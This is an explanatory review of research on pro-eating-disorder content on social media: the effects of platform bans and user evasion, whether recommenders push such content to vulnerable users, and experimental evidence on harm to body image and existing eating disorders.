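The 30% figure may not hold for pro-eating-disorder content in general, because people who identify themselves in their profiles may need hashtags less. There is no comparable figure from before 2012, so it isn't clear whether users abandoned hashtags because of the bans or had seldom used them. But the result shows a limitation of the Instagram research by Chancellor and colleagues, which covered only posts with tags and so would have lost track of anyone who responded to the ban by giving them up.

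Banning searches also does little if the platform recommends the same content elsewhere. When Gerrard followed the topic of bulimia, Tumblr showed a help message and, beneath it, "All the best things about bulimia will automatically show up on your dashboard." Pinterest sent almost daily emails suggesting more posts, and Instagram began recommending similar material after Gerrard saved some.

Gerrard concludes that blocking hashtags mainly protects people who are curious about these communities but don't yet belong to them, because members no longer need to search. That could be a considerable benefit, but neither Gerrard nor Chancellor and colleagues could have detected it, because they studied people who were already posting.

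### Do bans isolate communities?

A different argument against bans is that they cut people off from outside help. Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro (2013), in *Online networks of eating-disorder websites*, mapped French sites about anorexia and bulimia using software that follows links between web pages. They found 559 sites in March 2010 and 593 in March 2012, but only 296 of the 2010 sites remained. The sites formed tightly linked clusters, and by 2012 fewer links connected the clusters. Surviving sites had more links than the rest, mostly within their own cluster.

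Casilli compares censorship to squeezing the middle of a toothpaste tube, which forces the contents towards the ends. In 2010, a health campaign could have asked sites in the middle of the network to pass on its message. By 2012, the middle was nearly empty, and the researchers argue that doctors, families and charities would find it harder to reach these communities.

The two counts are weak evidence about the effect of Tumblr's ban, although Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happened to 'Self-Harm Blogs' After Tumblr Banned Them?* presented them as a test of it. Tumblr announced the ban only weeks before the second count, and the software worked less well on social networks than on ordinary websites. Casilli and colleagues had in mind broader pressure from proposed laws and from blogging companies that closed individual pages. They had no comparison group of sites without this pressure, and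 half of any set of amateur blogs might disappear within two years for other reasons. Casilli calls the counts "crude approximations", and they don't show how many people read the sites.

The researchers didn't test whether health campaigns became less effective either. A campaign doesn't have to rely on links between blogs. For instance, *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* is a randomized trial of advertisements shown directly to people as they look for such content.

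The argument has nonetheless influenced policy. Lawmakers in France and the United Kingdom proposed restrictions on these websites in the late 2000s, and a group of Italian MPs proposed jail terms for their authors in 2014 (Tubaro, 2014, *"Pro" ana?*). Casilli and Tubaro opposed one French proposal until legislators dropped it from the final law, according to CNRS, France's national research organization.

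### What removal does to the people who post

A ban can hurt the people whose posts it removes, even if it doesn't make a community more extreme. Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020), in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, interviewed 20 adults with past or current eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities to moderation. They also spent two years observing how people discussed eating disorders and moderation online.

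Several participants lost personal records they valued. Andrea (the names are pseudonyms) had posted her intrusive thoughts as a kind of diary, and rereading it during recovery showed her that the thoughts were becoming less frequent. Grace was trying to regain weight when Instagram removed a photograph of her because she looked too thin. She felt ashamed and "unworthy to be seen."

When Reddit banned a large eating disorder forum in 2018, some members lost people to talk to, and former members wrote that they couldn't always find that kind of support offline. One, who had been trying to recover, described an urge to return to disordered behaviour. Members also lost an archive of advice for difficult days. Reddit banned the forum as pro-eating-disorder, but many members understood "pro" to mean support for people with eating disorders, not for the disorders themselves.

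Reddit also "quarantines" some forums, putting them behind a warning and hiding them from search results and general feeds. Morgan, who had revived one such forum, said that growth and discussion almost stopped after the quarantine. Members became wary of posting because they felt watched.

Platforms often offer a helpline number when they remove content. Feuston and colleagues accept that this helps some people, but Marie felt insulted when she received one after losing an account she had kept for almost a decade. She took the message to mean "Now please go away."

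Feuston and colleagues chose participants who had experienced moderation, so the interviews can't show how common these harms are. They also didn't measure what happened to people who stopped seeing the posts. After Instagram banned Sasha's account, she opened another and made her posts "not as intense." Christy stopped posting thinspiration because she feared another ban. Feuston and colleagues regard this self-censorship as harmful. It may harm the person posting, but it may also mean that the ban worked for vulnerable viewers. One Tumblr user quoted in the paper worried that their own way of coping might "mess up some other kid."

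Some of these losses are avoidable. Feuston and colleagues propose that platforms return removed posts to the people who wrote them, who could then keep a private diary. Participants also described forums that made them feel safer by using content warnings or by keeping recovery and thinspiration in separate sections. These measures would preserve some of the support people get from posting, but content warnings don't protect people who ignore them.

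### Are communities worse where moderation is weak?

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared Twitter (now X), TikTok and Reddit, and found that extreme, isolated communities were more common where moderation was lighter. This is the opposite of what we would expect if moderation were their main cause. Twitter prohibited content that glorified self-harm but enforced the rule loosely. TikTok redirected searches for pro-anorexia content to mental health resources, and Reddit had banned its pro-anorexia forums.

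The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets from October 2022 to March 2023, about 15,000 TikTok videos, and nearly 400,000 posts and comments from 46 Reddit forums. On Twitter, they mapped who reposted whom and found several pro-anorexia groups whose members mostly reposted one another. Tags that glorified extreme thinness were closely linked to tags that glorified self-harm. On TikTok, eating disorder tags were more often about recovery and were linked to tags about accepting one's body. On Reddit, eating disorder forums were well connected to forums about fitness, dieting and mental health.

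The most closed communities were on the platform with the weakest enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that censorship is mainly what causes isolation. Stricter moderation also didn't seem to eliminate emotional support. On both Twitter and Reddit, posts in eating disorder communities tended to express distress, and the replies tended to be warmer.

However, the comparison doesn't show that moderation caused the differences. The researchers measured connections between people on Twitter but between forums on Reddit, so the two maps aren't directly comparable. Their Reddit data start in 2019, after the bans, so they leave out what happened to the people who had used the banned forums. TikTok blocks some of the search terms they used to find videos, which may have made the remaining content look more recovery-oriented than it was.

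They also rated posts for "toxicity", using software that detects insulting or obscene language. This is a poor measure of whether a post promotes an eating disorder. Twitter users who criticized pro-anorexia accounts often got high scores because they swore, while a polite post could encourage dangerous behaviour and score low. On TikTok, posts with tags that appeared to evade moderation scored higher for toxicity than posts with mainstream tags. Chancellor and colleagues found something similar on Instagram. However, several of the TikTok tags led to videos about recovery.

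The platforms are also not independent. Feuston and colleagues saw members of the banned Reddit forums join other sites. If some of them went to Twitter, the ban would have improved Reddit and worsened Twitter, and comparing the two would exaggerate the benefit of moderation even if the total harmful content stayed the same.

### Reconciling the findings

These findings are compatible if a ban affects casual and committed users differently. Someone who is mildly curious may give up when a search returns nothing, while a committed member can learn a new spelling of the search term, follow accounts directly or move to another platform. The remaining group is then smaller and more committed on average, so its posts may look more extreme and draw more engagement even if nobody in it has changed.

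Under this explanation, researchers who studied committed users would find evasion, closer ties and distress among those who lost their accounts. Lerman and colleagues, who compared whole platforms, would find less pro-eating-disorder content where moderation was stronger. A ban could then protect many people with little involvement in the community while harming some who relied on it for support.

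The type of ban probably matters too. People could still post to their existing followers after Instagram blocked a hashtag, but when Reddit closed a forum, its members lost their meeting place and everything they had written there. Evidence that people evaded hashtag blocks therefore doesn't show that closing a forum would fail, and the distress that followed a forum closure may not follow a hashtag block.

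To test this explanation, researchers would need to follow the same people across several platforms before and after a ban, along with similar people the ban didn't affect. They would have to include people who view the content without posting, and measure how much of it each person saw and whether their symptoms changed. If the explanation is right, casual users would see much less of the content after a ban, while committed users would see about as much as before but might lose support.

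None of these studies measured exposure or symptoms in that way. They counted posts, websites, likes and links, or interviewed people whose content had been removed by platforms. On a platform that relies on recommendations, exposure depends more on what the recommender shows people than on what they can find by searching.

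## Do recommenders show more of this content to vulnerable people?

People with eating disorders see far more dieting, body-focused and pro-eating-disorder content on TikTok than other users do, and teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies see more of it on Instagram. The evidence for this difference is fairly good, because researchers on both platforms counted what people saw instead of asking them to remember it. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from the recommender, since people preoccupied with food and weight may also seek out such posts. Experiments with artificial accounts suggest that people can be shown these posts without searching for them much.

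### What TikTok delivered to people with eating disorders

The most detailed evidence comes from data donation, in which users give researchers their own platform records. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed a month of records from 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. The records covered 1.03 million videos. The researchers identified four kinds of video: appearance-oriented, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" eating disorder videos, which resemble pro-anorexia content. They modelled how likely TikTok was to deliver each kind to each group, and how likely people were to "like" it.

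TikTok delivered more of all four kinds of video to people with eating disorders. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the results: 146% more appearance videos, 335% more dieting videos (a little over four times as many), 142% more exercise videos and 4,343% more toxic videos (about 44 times as many). People with more severe symptoms also had feeds that were more skewed towards these videos.

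A ratio as large as 44 is possible only if the controls received almost no toxic videos. In a later study of recovery content, Griffiths and colleagues counted the videos in the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, apparently the same participants as in the earlier study. On average, each person received 5,871 videos in a month, 39 of them pro-eating-disorder. If the 44-fold ratio applied to that count, a similar person without an eating disorder would have received about one. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the later one had no control group and, unlike the earlier one, used software to catch altered spellings of hashtags.

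Exposure among the 42 also varied widely around the average. Half received fewer than 14 pro-eating-disorder videos that month, or about one every two days. One person received 157, and such videos made up a fifth of the most extreme feed.

The 335% increase in dieting videos may therefore matter more than the 4,343% increase in toxic ones. If dieting videos made up 1% of an ordinary monthly feed of 5,871 videos, a 335% increase would add nearly 200 of them, compared with about 38 extra toxic videos. Most dieting videos break no rule, so a platform could remove every toxic video and most of the difference between the two groups would remain.

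Both studies classified videos by hashtag, so they missed harmful videos with no relevant tag, and most of the posts Gerrard sampled had no tag. If the researchers missed the same proportion of harmful videos in both groups, the counts are too low but the ratios are about right. If a larger share of the harmful videos shown to people with eating disorders had missing or disguised tags, the true gap is larger than reported.

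The sample is a more serious limitation. The researchers recruited through eating disorder charities and among psychology students at the University of Melbourne, and most of the participants with eating disorders were young women with anorexia. Only about 5% had binge eating disorder, which is more common than anorexia in the population. We can therefore learn little from the results about what TikTok delivers to people who binge, or to men.

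### Why likes explain little of the gap

People with eating disorders liked these videos only somewhat more often than the controls did, which does not easily explain the gap in exposure. In their 2026 review of research on TikTok, Griffiths and colleagues write that people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting content but much more likely to encounter it. They infer that the recommender was responding mainly to passive signals such as watch time.

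The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so heavier use doesn't explain the gap either. But people with eating disorders reported finding it much harder to stop.

A small difference in watch time could produce a large difference in exposure if it compounds. Suppose, as an invented example, that dieting videos start at 1% of everyone's feed and one user watches them 10% longer than other videos. If each update of the feed raised the ratio of dieting videos to other videos by 10%, dieting videos would make up about 4% of this user's feed after 15 updates. They would still make up 1% of the feed of someone who watched all videos for equally long. Real recommenders also mix in other topics, but the example shows how a person could end up with four times as many dieting videos without strongly preferring them.

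A slightly higher rate of liking could compound in the same way, so the small difference in likes doesn't completely rule them out as a cause. The better reason to suspect watch time is that the recommender has much more of it to learn from. People can also ask for more dieting videos without liking any, by searching for them or following people who make them.

Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, found that students who engaged more with videos about appearance and eating were also recommended more of them, and that these recommendations were in turn associated with more symptoms. This is consistent with engagement increasing exposure, but the same correlation would appear if exposure increased engagement, since people can only engage with videos they see.

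### What Instagram showed to unhappy teenagers

Meta found a similar pattern on Instagram in an unpublished study, which Reuters revealed in *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025). During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually classified a sample of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months.

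The researchers counted a post as eating-disorder-adjacent if it prominently showed certain body parts, explicitly judged body types, or was about disordered eating or negative body image. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carries the Reuters text, such posts made up 10.5% of the content seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3% for the other 926.

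The share for the whole sample would have looked much less worrying:

(223 × 10.5% + 926 × 3.3%) ÷ 1,149 ≈ 4.7%

This pooled figure means that about one post in 21 was adjacent, but for the vulnerable group it was more than one in ten. If every teenager viewed the same number of posts, the 223 teenagers in that group made up 19% of the sample but received about 43% of all the adjacent content. If they viewed 50% more posts than the others, they received more than half of it.

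The unhappier teenagers also saw more of other sensitive material, including posts Meta classified as "Risky behavior", "Harm & Cruelty" and "Suffering". Altogether, such content made up 27% of what they saw, against 13.6% for the teenagers who hadn't reported negative feelings. Instagram's recommender may have shown these teenagers more distressing posts of many kinds because such posts held their attention. Or unhappy teenagers may simply use Instagram differently, by following different people or spending more time in the parts of the app that recommend posts from strangers.

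Nearly all of the sensitive content, 98.5%, would have escaped the tools that Meta already used to find violations of its rules.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not "establish the causal direction" of their findings, and that the teenagers might have been seeking the material out. The researchers also grouped teenagers by whether they felt bad after using Instagram, without measuring their vulnerability beforehand, and some may have felt bad because of the posts. Two equally secure teenagers could land in different groups just because one happened to see more body-focused content. This is less of a problem for the TikTok study, which compared people with a diagnosed illness to people without one.

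Sex could also explain part of the gap. Girls may both see more fashion and beauty posts than boys and report more dissatisfaction with their bodies, which would produce a gap even if Instagram treated dissatisfied and satisfied girls alike. The published figures don't separate girls from boys.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram is profiling psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeding them more harmful content, and pointed out that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from searches. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He added that since July 2025, the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram.

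### The leak of 2021

Meta's research on this subject first became widely known in September 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) described internal presentations from the previous three years. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2020, the company's researchers warned that the Explore page, where a recommender selects photos and videos, could send users deep into harmful content.

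Facebook disputed the newspaper's interpretation, saying that the one-in-three figure applied to girls who already had body image problems, not to all girls, according to PhoneArena's *Facebook fires back after statistics show Instagram is toxic to teens*. For 11 of the slide's 12 issues, including eating problems, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Body image was the exception. On 29 September, Raychoudhury (2021) accused the Journal in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* of mischaracterizing the research, and published two of the presentations with notes on each slide.

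Some of these objections are sound. According to the notes in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the questions about body image. Even with a random sample of that size, a result of one in three would have a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. The other presentation, Facebook (2019), includes a warning that its survey used a non-random set of users and relied on their own impressions. The notes also suggest that teenagers unhappy with their lives may be more inclined to blame Instagram, just as they are more inclined to report worse experiences in other parts of life.

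The correction about the one in three means that the reported harm was concentrated among girls who already had a problem, which is what one would expect if the feed were harming a vulnerable minority. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May 2021 that the app's effect on teenagers' wellbeing was probably "quite small". He later told the Journal that some of the issues weren't necessarily widespread but that their impact on people might be huge. Both statements could be true if the first is about the average teenager and the second is about a few.

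The leak provides weaker evidence than Meta's later study does about whether Instagram shows vulnerable users more of this content. Its most publicized slides recorded what teenagers said about their feelings, not which posts Instagram had shown them. But the Journal also reported that surveys of tens of thousands of people in 2021 had paired users' answers with records of what they saw. Facebook could therefore have compared the feeds of vulnerable and other users at least two years before it ran the study that Reuters revealed.

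### What happens when an account lingers

In a test-account audit, researchers create artificial accounts, make them behave in set ways and record what the platform recommends. The accounts have no illness or preferences, so if two of them behave differently and get different feeds, the behaviour is probably the cause.

In a simple test in 2021, staff of US Senator Richard Blumenthal registered an Instagram account as a 13-year-old girl and followed several accounts associated with extreme dieting and eating disorders. Blumenthal told a Senate hearing that within a day, Instagram was recommending only accounts that promoted eating disorders and self-injury. The test shows that Instagram would recommend more of this content to a child who already followed such accounts, but not that it would introduce the content to a child who didn't.

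Lindsay Dubin, a 19-year-old interviewed by Wells and colleagues, wanted to exercise more and searched Instagram for workouts. Her Explore page then filled up with posts about losing weight and the "ideal" body. This is only one person's experience, and her description doesn't include what else she looked at, but it shows why researchers have wanted to control what an Instagram account does from its first day.

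Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, did so on TikTok, for mental health content in general. They ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as feeling lonely and depressed, and the other half searched for help. After that, the accounts only scrolled. An AI model judged whether each video was about mental health, and the account then followed one of three rules:

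- "Engaged" accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than the seven or so that every video received, and skipped the rest.
- "Avoidant" accounts did the opposite, skipping mental health videos and watching other videos for longer.
- "Passive" accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

None of the accounts liked a video or followed anyone. Even so, mental health videos made up about 45% of engaged accounts' feeds, compared with 11–13% for avoidant accounts and 16–20% for passive ones. The shares were similar on the first day. The engaged accounts' share then climbed over several days, while the others' fell sharply on the second day and stayed low.

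This is strong evidence that watch time alone can reshape a feed within days. It also supports the explanation Griffiths and colleagues proposed for their results, since there were no likes here to cause the difference. Compared with watch time, whether an account had originally searched for help or expressed distress made little difference to how many mental health videos it received, though it did affect which kind.

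The avoidant accounts were programmed to skip mental health videos consistently, but after a week those videos still made up more than a tenth of their feeds. Jamie and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of the searches on the first day. But they ran no accounts without the searches, so some of that share may be what TikTok shows any new user.

The audit has other limitations. It covered depression and mental health, not eating disorders, and TikTok may handle those topics differently. The model mislabelled a fair number of videos, although it probably made similar mistakes for all the accounts. Watching every relevant video for an extra 25 seconds also gives a much stronger and steadier signal than most people would. The audit shows that the mechanism exists, but the size of its effect on a real person with an eating disorder could be quite different.

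### From recovery posts to harmful ones

People with eating disorders describe something similar. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 17 British women aged 18 to 25 who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. The women brought up algorithms without being asked about them. Several said they had watched a single unhelpful video and then received many more. One said that after watching a video she knew she shouldn't, "you just get more and more and more."

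The escalation sometimes began with harmless content. One woman thought she had liked a recovery video and had since received videos about disordered eating that she couldn't get rid of. Another said her feed alternated between recovery and weight loss, which she regarded as opposites.

Optimizing for engagement doesn't by itself separate recovery videos from pro-eating-disorder videos if both hold the same people's attention, and the people who post them don't always separate them either. When Griffiths and colleagues sorted TikTok videos by hashtag, about a quarter of those with a recovery tag also had a pro-eating-disorder tag. They suggest that some people add both kinds of tag to reach a larger audience. Participants' feeds contained an average of 139 recovery videos a month, compared with 39 pro-eating-disorder videos, so someone who is ill has many opportunities to signal an interest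 in eating disorders by watching recovery videos.

The strong correlation between the two kinds of video in people's feeds doesn't show which came first. Golbeck's study of Pinterest, described by Griffiths and colleagues, comes closer. Golbeck found that after people viewed recovery posts, Pinterest's recommendations included material that reinforced eating disorders. Jamie and colleagues found a similar pattern for mental health in general. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, and the reverse was true for those that had searched for expressions of distress. But every help-seeking account received some harmful videos, and some of these videos were about suicide and self-harm.

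Recovery content can also be harmful in itself, even if it doesn't lead viewers to other harmful content. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) mentions an adolescent girl whose feed was full of videos intended to combat anorexia. She said they inspired her to restrict her eating. A platform that replaced all pro-eating-disorder videos with well-meaning ones might still have harmed her.

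Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had a current or past eating disorder. They complained of repetitive weight-loss videos, and some felt "bombarded" by diet and fitness advertisements after engaging with posts about eating disorders. But many also relied on the same platforms for recovery advice and encouragement, and some had improved their feeds by blocking and unfollowing accounts. In *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content*, the lead researcher, Saukko, stresses that these are people's own accounts and can't show what caused a relapse.

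### Do vulnerable users seek it out?

The main rival explanation is that people with eating disorders see more of this content because they look for it. There is good evidence that some do. One woman interviewed by Parnell and colleagues said she searched people's profiles for photographs from when they were underweight. Another said a "morbid curiosity" made her look for posts she knew would make her feel worse. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues cite a survey of 78 young patients, in which those who said TikTok had lowered their self-esteem were more likely to have searched for or browsed videos about dieting and recovery. They also cite a nine-week study in which students with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating.

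But searching doesn't seem to account for all of the exposure. In *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, 51.7% of the TikTok users surveyed said they had encountered content about body image, diet or fitness without actively searching for it. Most of them probably weren't ill, and people may forget or underreport their searches. The remaining respondents, nearly half, may have searched for it at least once.

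None of the available methods can settle the matter alone, but they have different weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Donated TikTok records (Griffiths and colleagues) | That people misremember what they saw, or that those with eating disorders just use TikTok more | Whether they searched for the videos or followed the people who made them |
| Meta's study of Instagram | That unhappy teenagers only imagine that they see more of this content | Whether the posts caused the unhappiness, and whether the teenagers sought them out |
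| Test accounts on TikTok (Jamie and colleagues) | That a feed changes only when a user likes, follows or keeps searching | Whether real people linger enough to have the same effect, and whether it applies to eating disorder content |
| Interviews (Parnell and colleagues) | That everyone who sees the content wanted to see it | How common the experience is, and what the recommender actually did |

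Both explanations are probably partly right. People with eating disorders give the recommender more signals of interest, some deliberately and some not, and it then shows them more of this content than they would otherwise have seen. The studies don't show how much each contributes. The strongest evidence that seeking isn't the whole explanation is that the test accounts' feeds changed although the accounts never searched again after the first day. The interviews are the strongest evidence that the recommender isn't solely responsible, because several women admitted to looking for the content themselves.

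It is also hard to separate seeking this content from being targeted with it. One woman in Parnell and colleagues' study said that she never sought it out, but whenever it appeared in her feed, she wanted to look at the account that posted it. She hated herself for looking, and sometimes pressed "not interested" afterwards. Parnell and colleagues suspect that visiting the account may have cancelled out the button's effect. She had some part in what she saw, but it would be wrong to treat those visits as a request for more.

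A platform could measure the recommender's contribution with an experiment on volunteers with eating disorders. For a random half of them, it could stop using watch time on body-focused and dieting videos to choose what to show next, without changing how it uses their searches and follows. If their exposure to this content fell nearly to that of other users, the use of watch time would account for most of the difference between the two groups. If their exposure barely changed, the volunteers would mostly be finding the content themselves, and changing how the feed uses watch time would do little to protect them.

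## Does seeing this content cause or worsen eating disorders?

Experiments show fairly well that pro-eating-disorder content makes women feel slightly worse about their bodies within minutes. The evidence that it worsens an existing eating disorder is weaker, though it comes from several sources. Researchers don't yet know whether it causes eating disorders in healthy people, because the studies that followed people over time were small and short. But a feed that sends this content to people who are already ill could do serious harm even if the content never made a healthy person ill.

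Barakat and colleagues call something a "correlate" if it occurs alongside a disorder, a "risk factor" if it comes before the disorder, and a "causal risk factor" if manipulating it changes the outcome. Experiments suggest that seeing this content is a causal risk factor for a brief drop in body satisfaction. It is also an established correlate of eating disorders, but so far there is little evidence that it is a risk factor for them, causal or otherwise.

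### What a few minutes of viewing does

In an early experiment cited in *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age* (Peebles, Wilson and colleagues, 2012), Bardone-Cone and Cass randomly assigned 235 female students to view a mock pro-anorexia website, a fashion site or a home décor site. After 25 minutes, the students who had viewed the pro-anorexia site were in a worse mood than the others, thought of themselves as heavier and compared themselves more with the images. They also thought they were more likely to exercise and think about their weight soon.

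Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, ran a similar experiment with TikTok videos. In 2021 they recruited 273 women aged 18 to 28, nearly all living in Australia. They randomly assigned 126 to watch a compilation of pro-anorexia videos and 147 to watch a neutral one of nature, cooking, animal and comedy videos. Each compilation lasted seven or eight minutes. The pro-anorexia one included about six minutes on disordered eating and another minute of fitspiration.

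Before and after watching the videos, the women rated how they felt about their bodies at that moment on a nine-point scale. They also answered 22 questions about how far they had adopted society's appearance ideals and how much pressure they felt to meet them, with total scores from 22 to 110.

| Measure | Videos | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body satisfaction | Pro-anorexia | 4.10 | 3.66 | −0.44 |
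| Body satisfaction | Neutral | 4.39 | 4.22 | −0.17 |
| Appearance ideals and pressure | Pro-anorexia | 68.91 | 70.79 | +1.88 |
| Appearance ideals and pressure | Neutral | 67.18 | 66.80 | −0.38 |

Body satisfaction also fell among the women who watched neutral videos, so the pro-anorexia videos can't account for the whole 0.44-point drop. Subtracting the neutral group's drop leaves 0.27 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations of the women's initial scores. A shift of that size would move a typical woman from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The effect on appearance ideals was also about 0.16 standard deviations. The type of video a woman watched explained about 3% of the variation in score changes on each measure.

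Blackburn and Hogg offer two explanations for the neutral group's drop. Answering the same questions twice in a short time may have made the women more critical of their bodies, in which case subtracting the drop is the right correction. But about two minutes of the neutral compilation showed arms, legs or other body parts, which may have led the women to compare themselves too. If so, the neutral videos weren't fully neutral, and 0.27 is an underestimate.

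TikTok responded that the study "has significant limitations" and was three years old, according to HealthDay's *TikTok Videos Glamorize Eating Disorders and Harm Women's Body Image*. It does have limitations. Of the 838 women who agreed to take part, 555 didn't complete enough of the survey for the researchers to use their answers. Most of them left during questions about their bodies or their eating, before seeing the videos, so their leaving can't easily explain the difference between the groups. But the women who remained may have been less troubled than those who left. The researchers also measured the effect only once, straight after the videos, so it's unclear how long it lasted.

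Blackburn and Hogg argue that the effect on people's daily lives is probably much greater, since most of the sample used TikTok for up to two hours a day. That would be true if small drops added up, but people might also recover between sessions or get used to what they see. In the study, scores on a test of disordered eating averaged 14.8 among the lightest daily users and 19.1 among the heaviest, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

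### Larger effects in the older research

Studies of pro-eating-disorder websites found larger effects. *A Meta-Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) pooled nine studies. Exposure was associated with more body dissatisfaction (by 0.41 standard deviations), dieting (0.68) and negative emotion (1.00). The meta-analysis found no clear effect on bulimic symptoms, though only four studies had measured these.

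The figure of 0.41 is more than twice what Blackburn and Hogg found. A website devoted to eating disorders may affect people more than a few minutes of mixed video does. But Rodgers and colleagues included any study of the relationship between exposure and symptoms, not only experiments, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of people who visit such sites. The figure for negative emotion is the largest but rests on only three studies.

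Most experiments measure feelings, which may not affect what people do. Jett, LaPorte and Wanchisn (2010), in *Impact of exposure to pro-eating disorder websites on eating behaviour*, asked female students with no history of an eating disorder to keep food diaries. The students then spent an hour and a half on pro-eating-disorder websites, on websites about healthy eating and exercise, or on tourism websites. Those who viewed the pro-eating-disorder sites reported eating about a fifth less the following week than the week before. They also said they used techniques from the sites, and the changes persisted for three weeks after the study.

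This is the most alarming experimental result, but also one of the less reliable. Newswise's *Pro eating disorder website viewings encourage dangerous calorie drop in college women*, a university press release, reports that 73 of the 90 students completed the study, and that 21 of the 25 who viewed the pro-eating-disorder sites cut their intake. The students recorded their own food, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. If the students did eat a fifth less, an afternoon's reading affected healthy young women for a surprisingly long time, and researchers should have repeated the experiment with a larger group. It would be hard to get approval for that now; even in 2010, the researchers counselled participants afterwards to guard against lasting effects.

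### How the content might do harm

Psychologists have two main explanations, which are compatible. One is appearance comparison. In 1954 Leon Festinger proposed that people judge themselves by comparing themselves with others. People who compare their bodies with ones they consider more attractive tend to feel less satisfied with their own afterward, and a feed shows them a new body to compare themselves with every few seconds.

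Pryde and Prichard tested part of this explanation by showing young Australian women fitspiration videos from TikTok. Blackburn and Hogg report that the videos increased comparison and worsened mood but had no overall effect on body dissatisfaction. The women's comparisons did, however, help explain how the videos affected their body image. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that the selected videos lacked the harmful themes common in fitspiration, and that exercise videos may direct attention to what a body can do instead of how it looks.

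People with eating disorders seem to compare their appearance with others' far more often than people without them. Griffiths and colleagues asked participants in their TikTok study how often they compared their appearance with that of people on the app. Those with eating disorders averaged 0.86 standard deviations higher than the healthy controls, which puts a typical person with an eating disorder at about the 80th percentile of the controls. In research that Blackburn and Hogg cite, adolescents with eating disorders also compared their bodies with others' more than adolescents with depression did, which makes it less likely that frequent comparison is just a sign of being unhappy.

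The other explanation is that people adopt the thin ideal as their own standard, rather than just knowing that society prizes thinness. Psychologists call this "internalisation". People who internalise the ideal see any gap between it and their own bodies as a personal failing, and dieting seems like the remedy. In the "tripartite influence model", pressure from media, family and peers leads people to internalise the ideal. In one experiment cited by Blackburn and Hogg, adolescents felt worse about their own bodies after hearing thin young women complain of feeling fat. TikTok may combine media and peer pressure, because many of the people in its videos are ordinary users of about the viewer's age.

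Both mechanisms can operate even when a video doesn't promote an eating disorder. Viewers can compare themselves with any body they see, and an ordinary weight-loss video can teach the thin ideal as well as a pro-anorexia post can. Blackburn and Hogg describe another experiment, by McComb and Mills, in which images of a fashionable figure with a small waist and full hips left female students more dissatisfied than images of very thin or very fit women did.

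The evidence for these mechanisms is still incomplete. Blackburn and Hogg didn't measure comparison, so they can't show that it caused the drop in body satisfaction. In *Social Media Use, Body Image, and Eating Disorder Symptoms*, Dubicka, Elvins and colleagues (2026) write that the psychological mechanisms "remain poorly understood".

### Does it make an existing disorder worse?

The most direct experiment is in a master's thesis by Green, which Blackburn and Hogg cite. People with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after viewing ten minutes of pro-anorexia content on Tumblr. The experiment doesn't show whether such content changes the course of an illness that may last for years.

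Most of the evidence on longer-term effects comes from self-reports. In 2006, Peebles and colleagues surveyed 1,291 adults who used pro-eating-disorder websites. More than half said the sites had changed their eating habits, and 61% said they had tried a new way of losing weight or purging because of the sites. Heavy users, who had visited at least daily for a year or more, scored 4.9 out of 6 on a standard measure of eating disorder symptoms, compared with 4.0 for light users. *The Effects of Viewing Pro-Eating Disorder Websites* (2013), a review of seven studies, reports that among people with eating disorders, viewing such sites is associated with longer illness and more hospital stays.

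The causation behind these correlations could run in either direction. People who have been ill for longer have had more time to find the websites, and those who are more severely ill may have more reason to use them. The reports of new behaviour are harder to explain this way, because people said the sites had led to it, though some of them might have learned the same things elsewhere.

Praet, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour*, interviewed seven Belgian girls aged 15 to 17 with anorexia. The girls said they saw posts about food, exercise and thin bodies, compared themselves with them, felt ashamed or inadequate, and then changed how they ate or exercised. One used videos of other people's daily meals to make sure she ate less than they did. Their interests narrowed as well. A girl who used to look at "creative things and cheerful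 things" said she now noticed mainly people's bodies and food.

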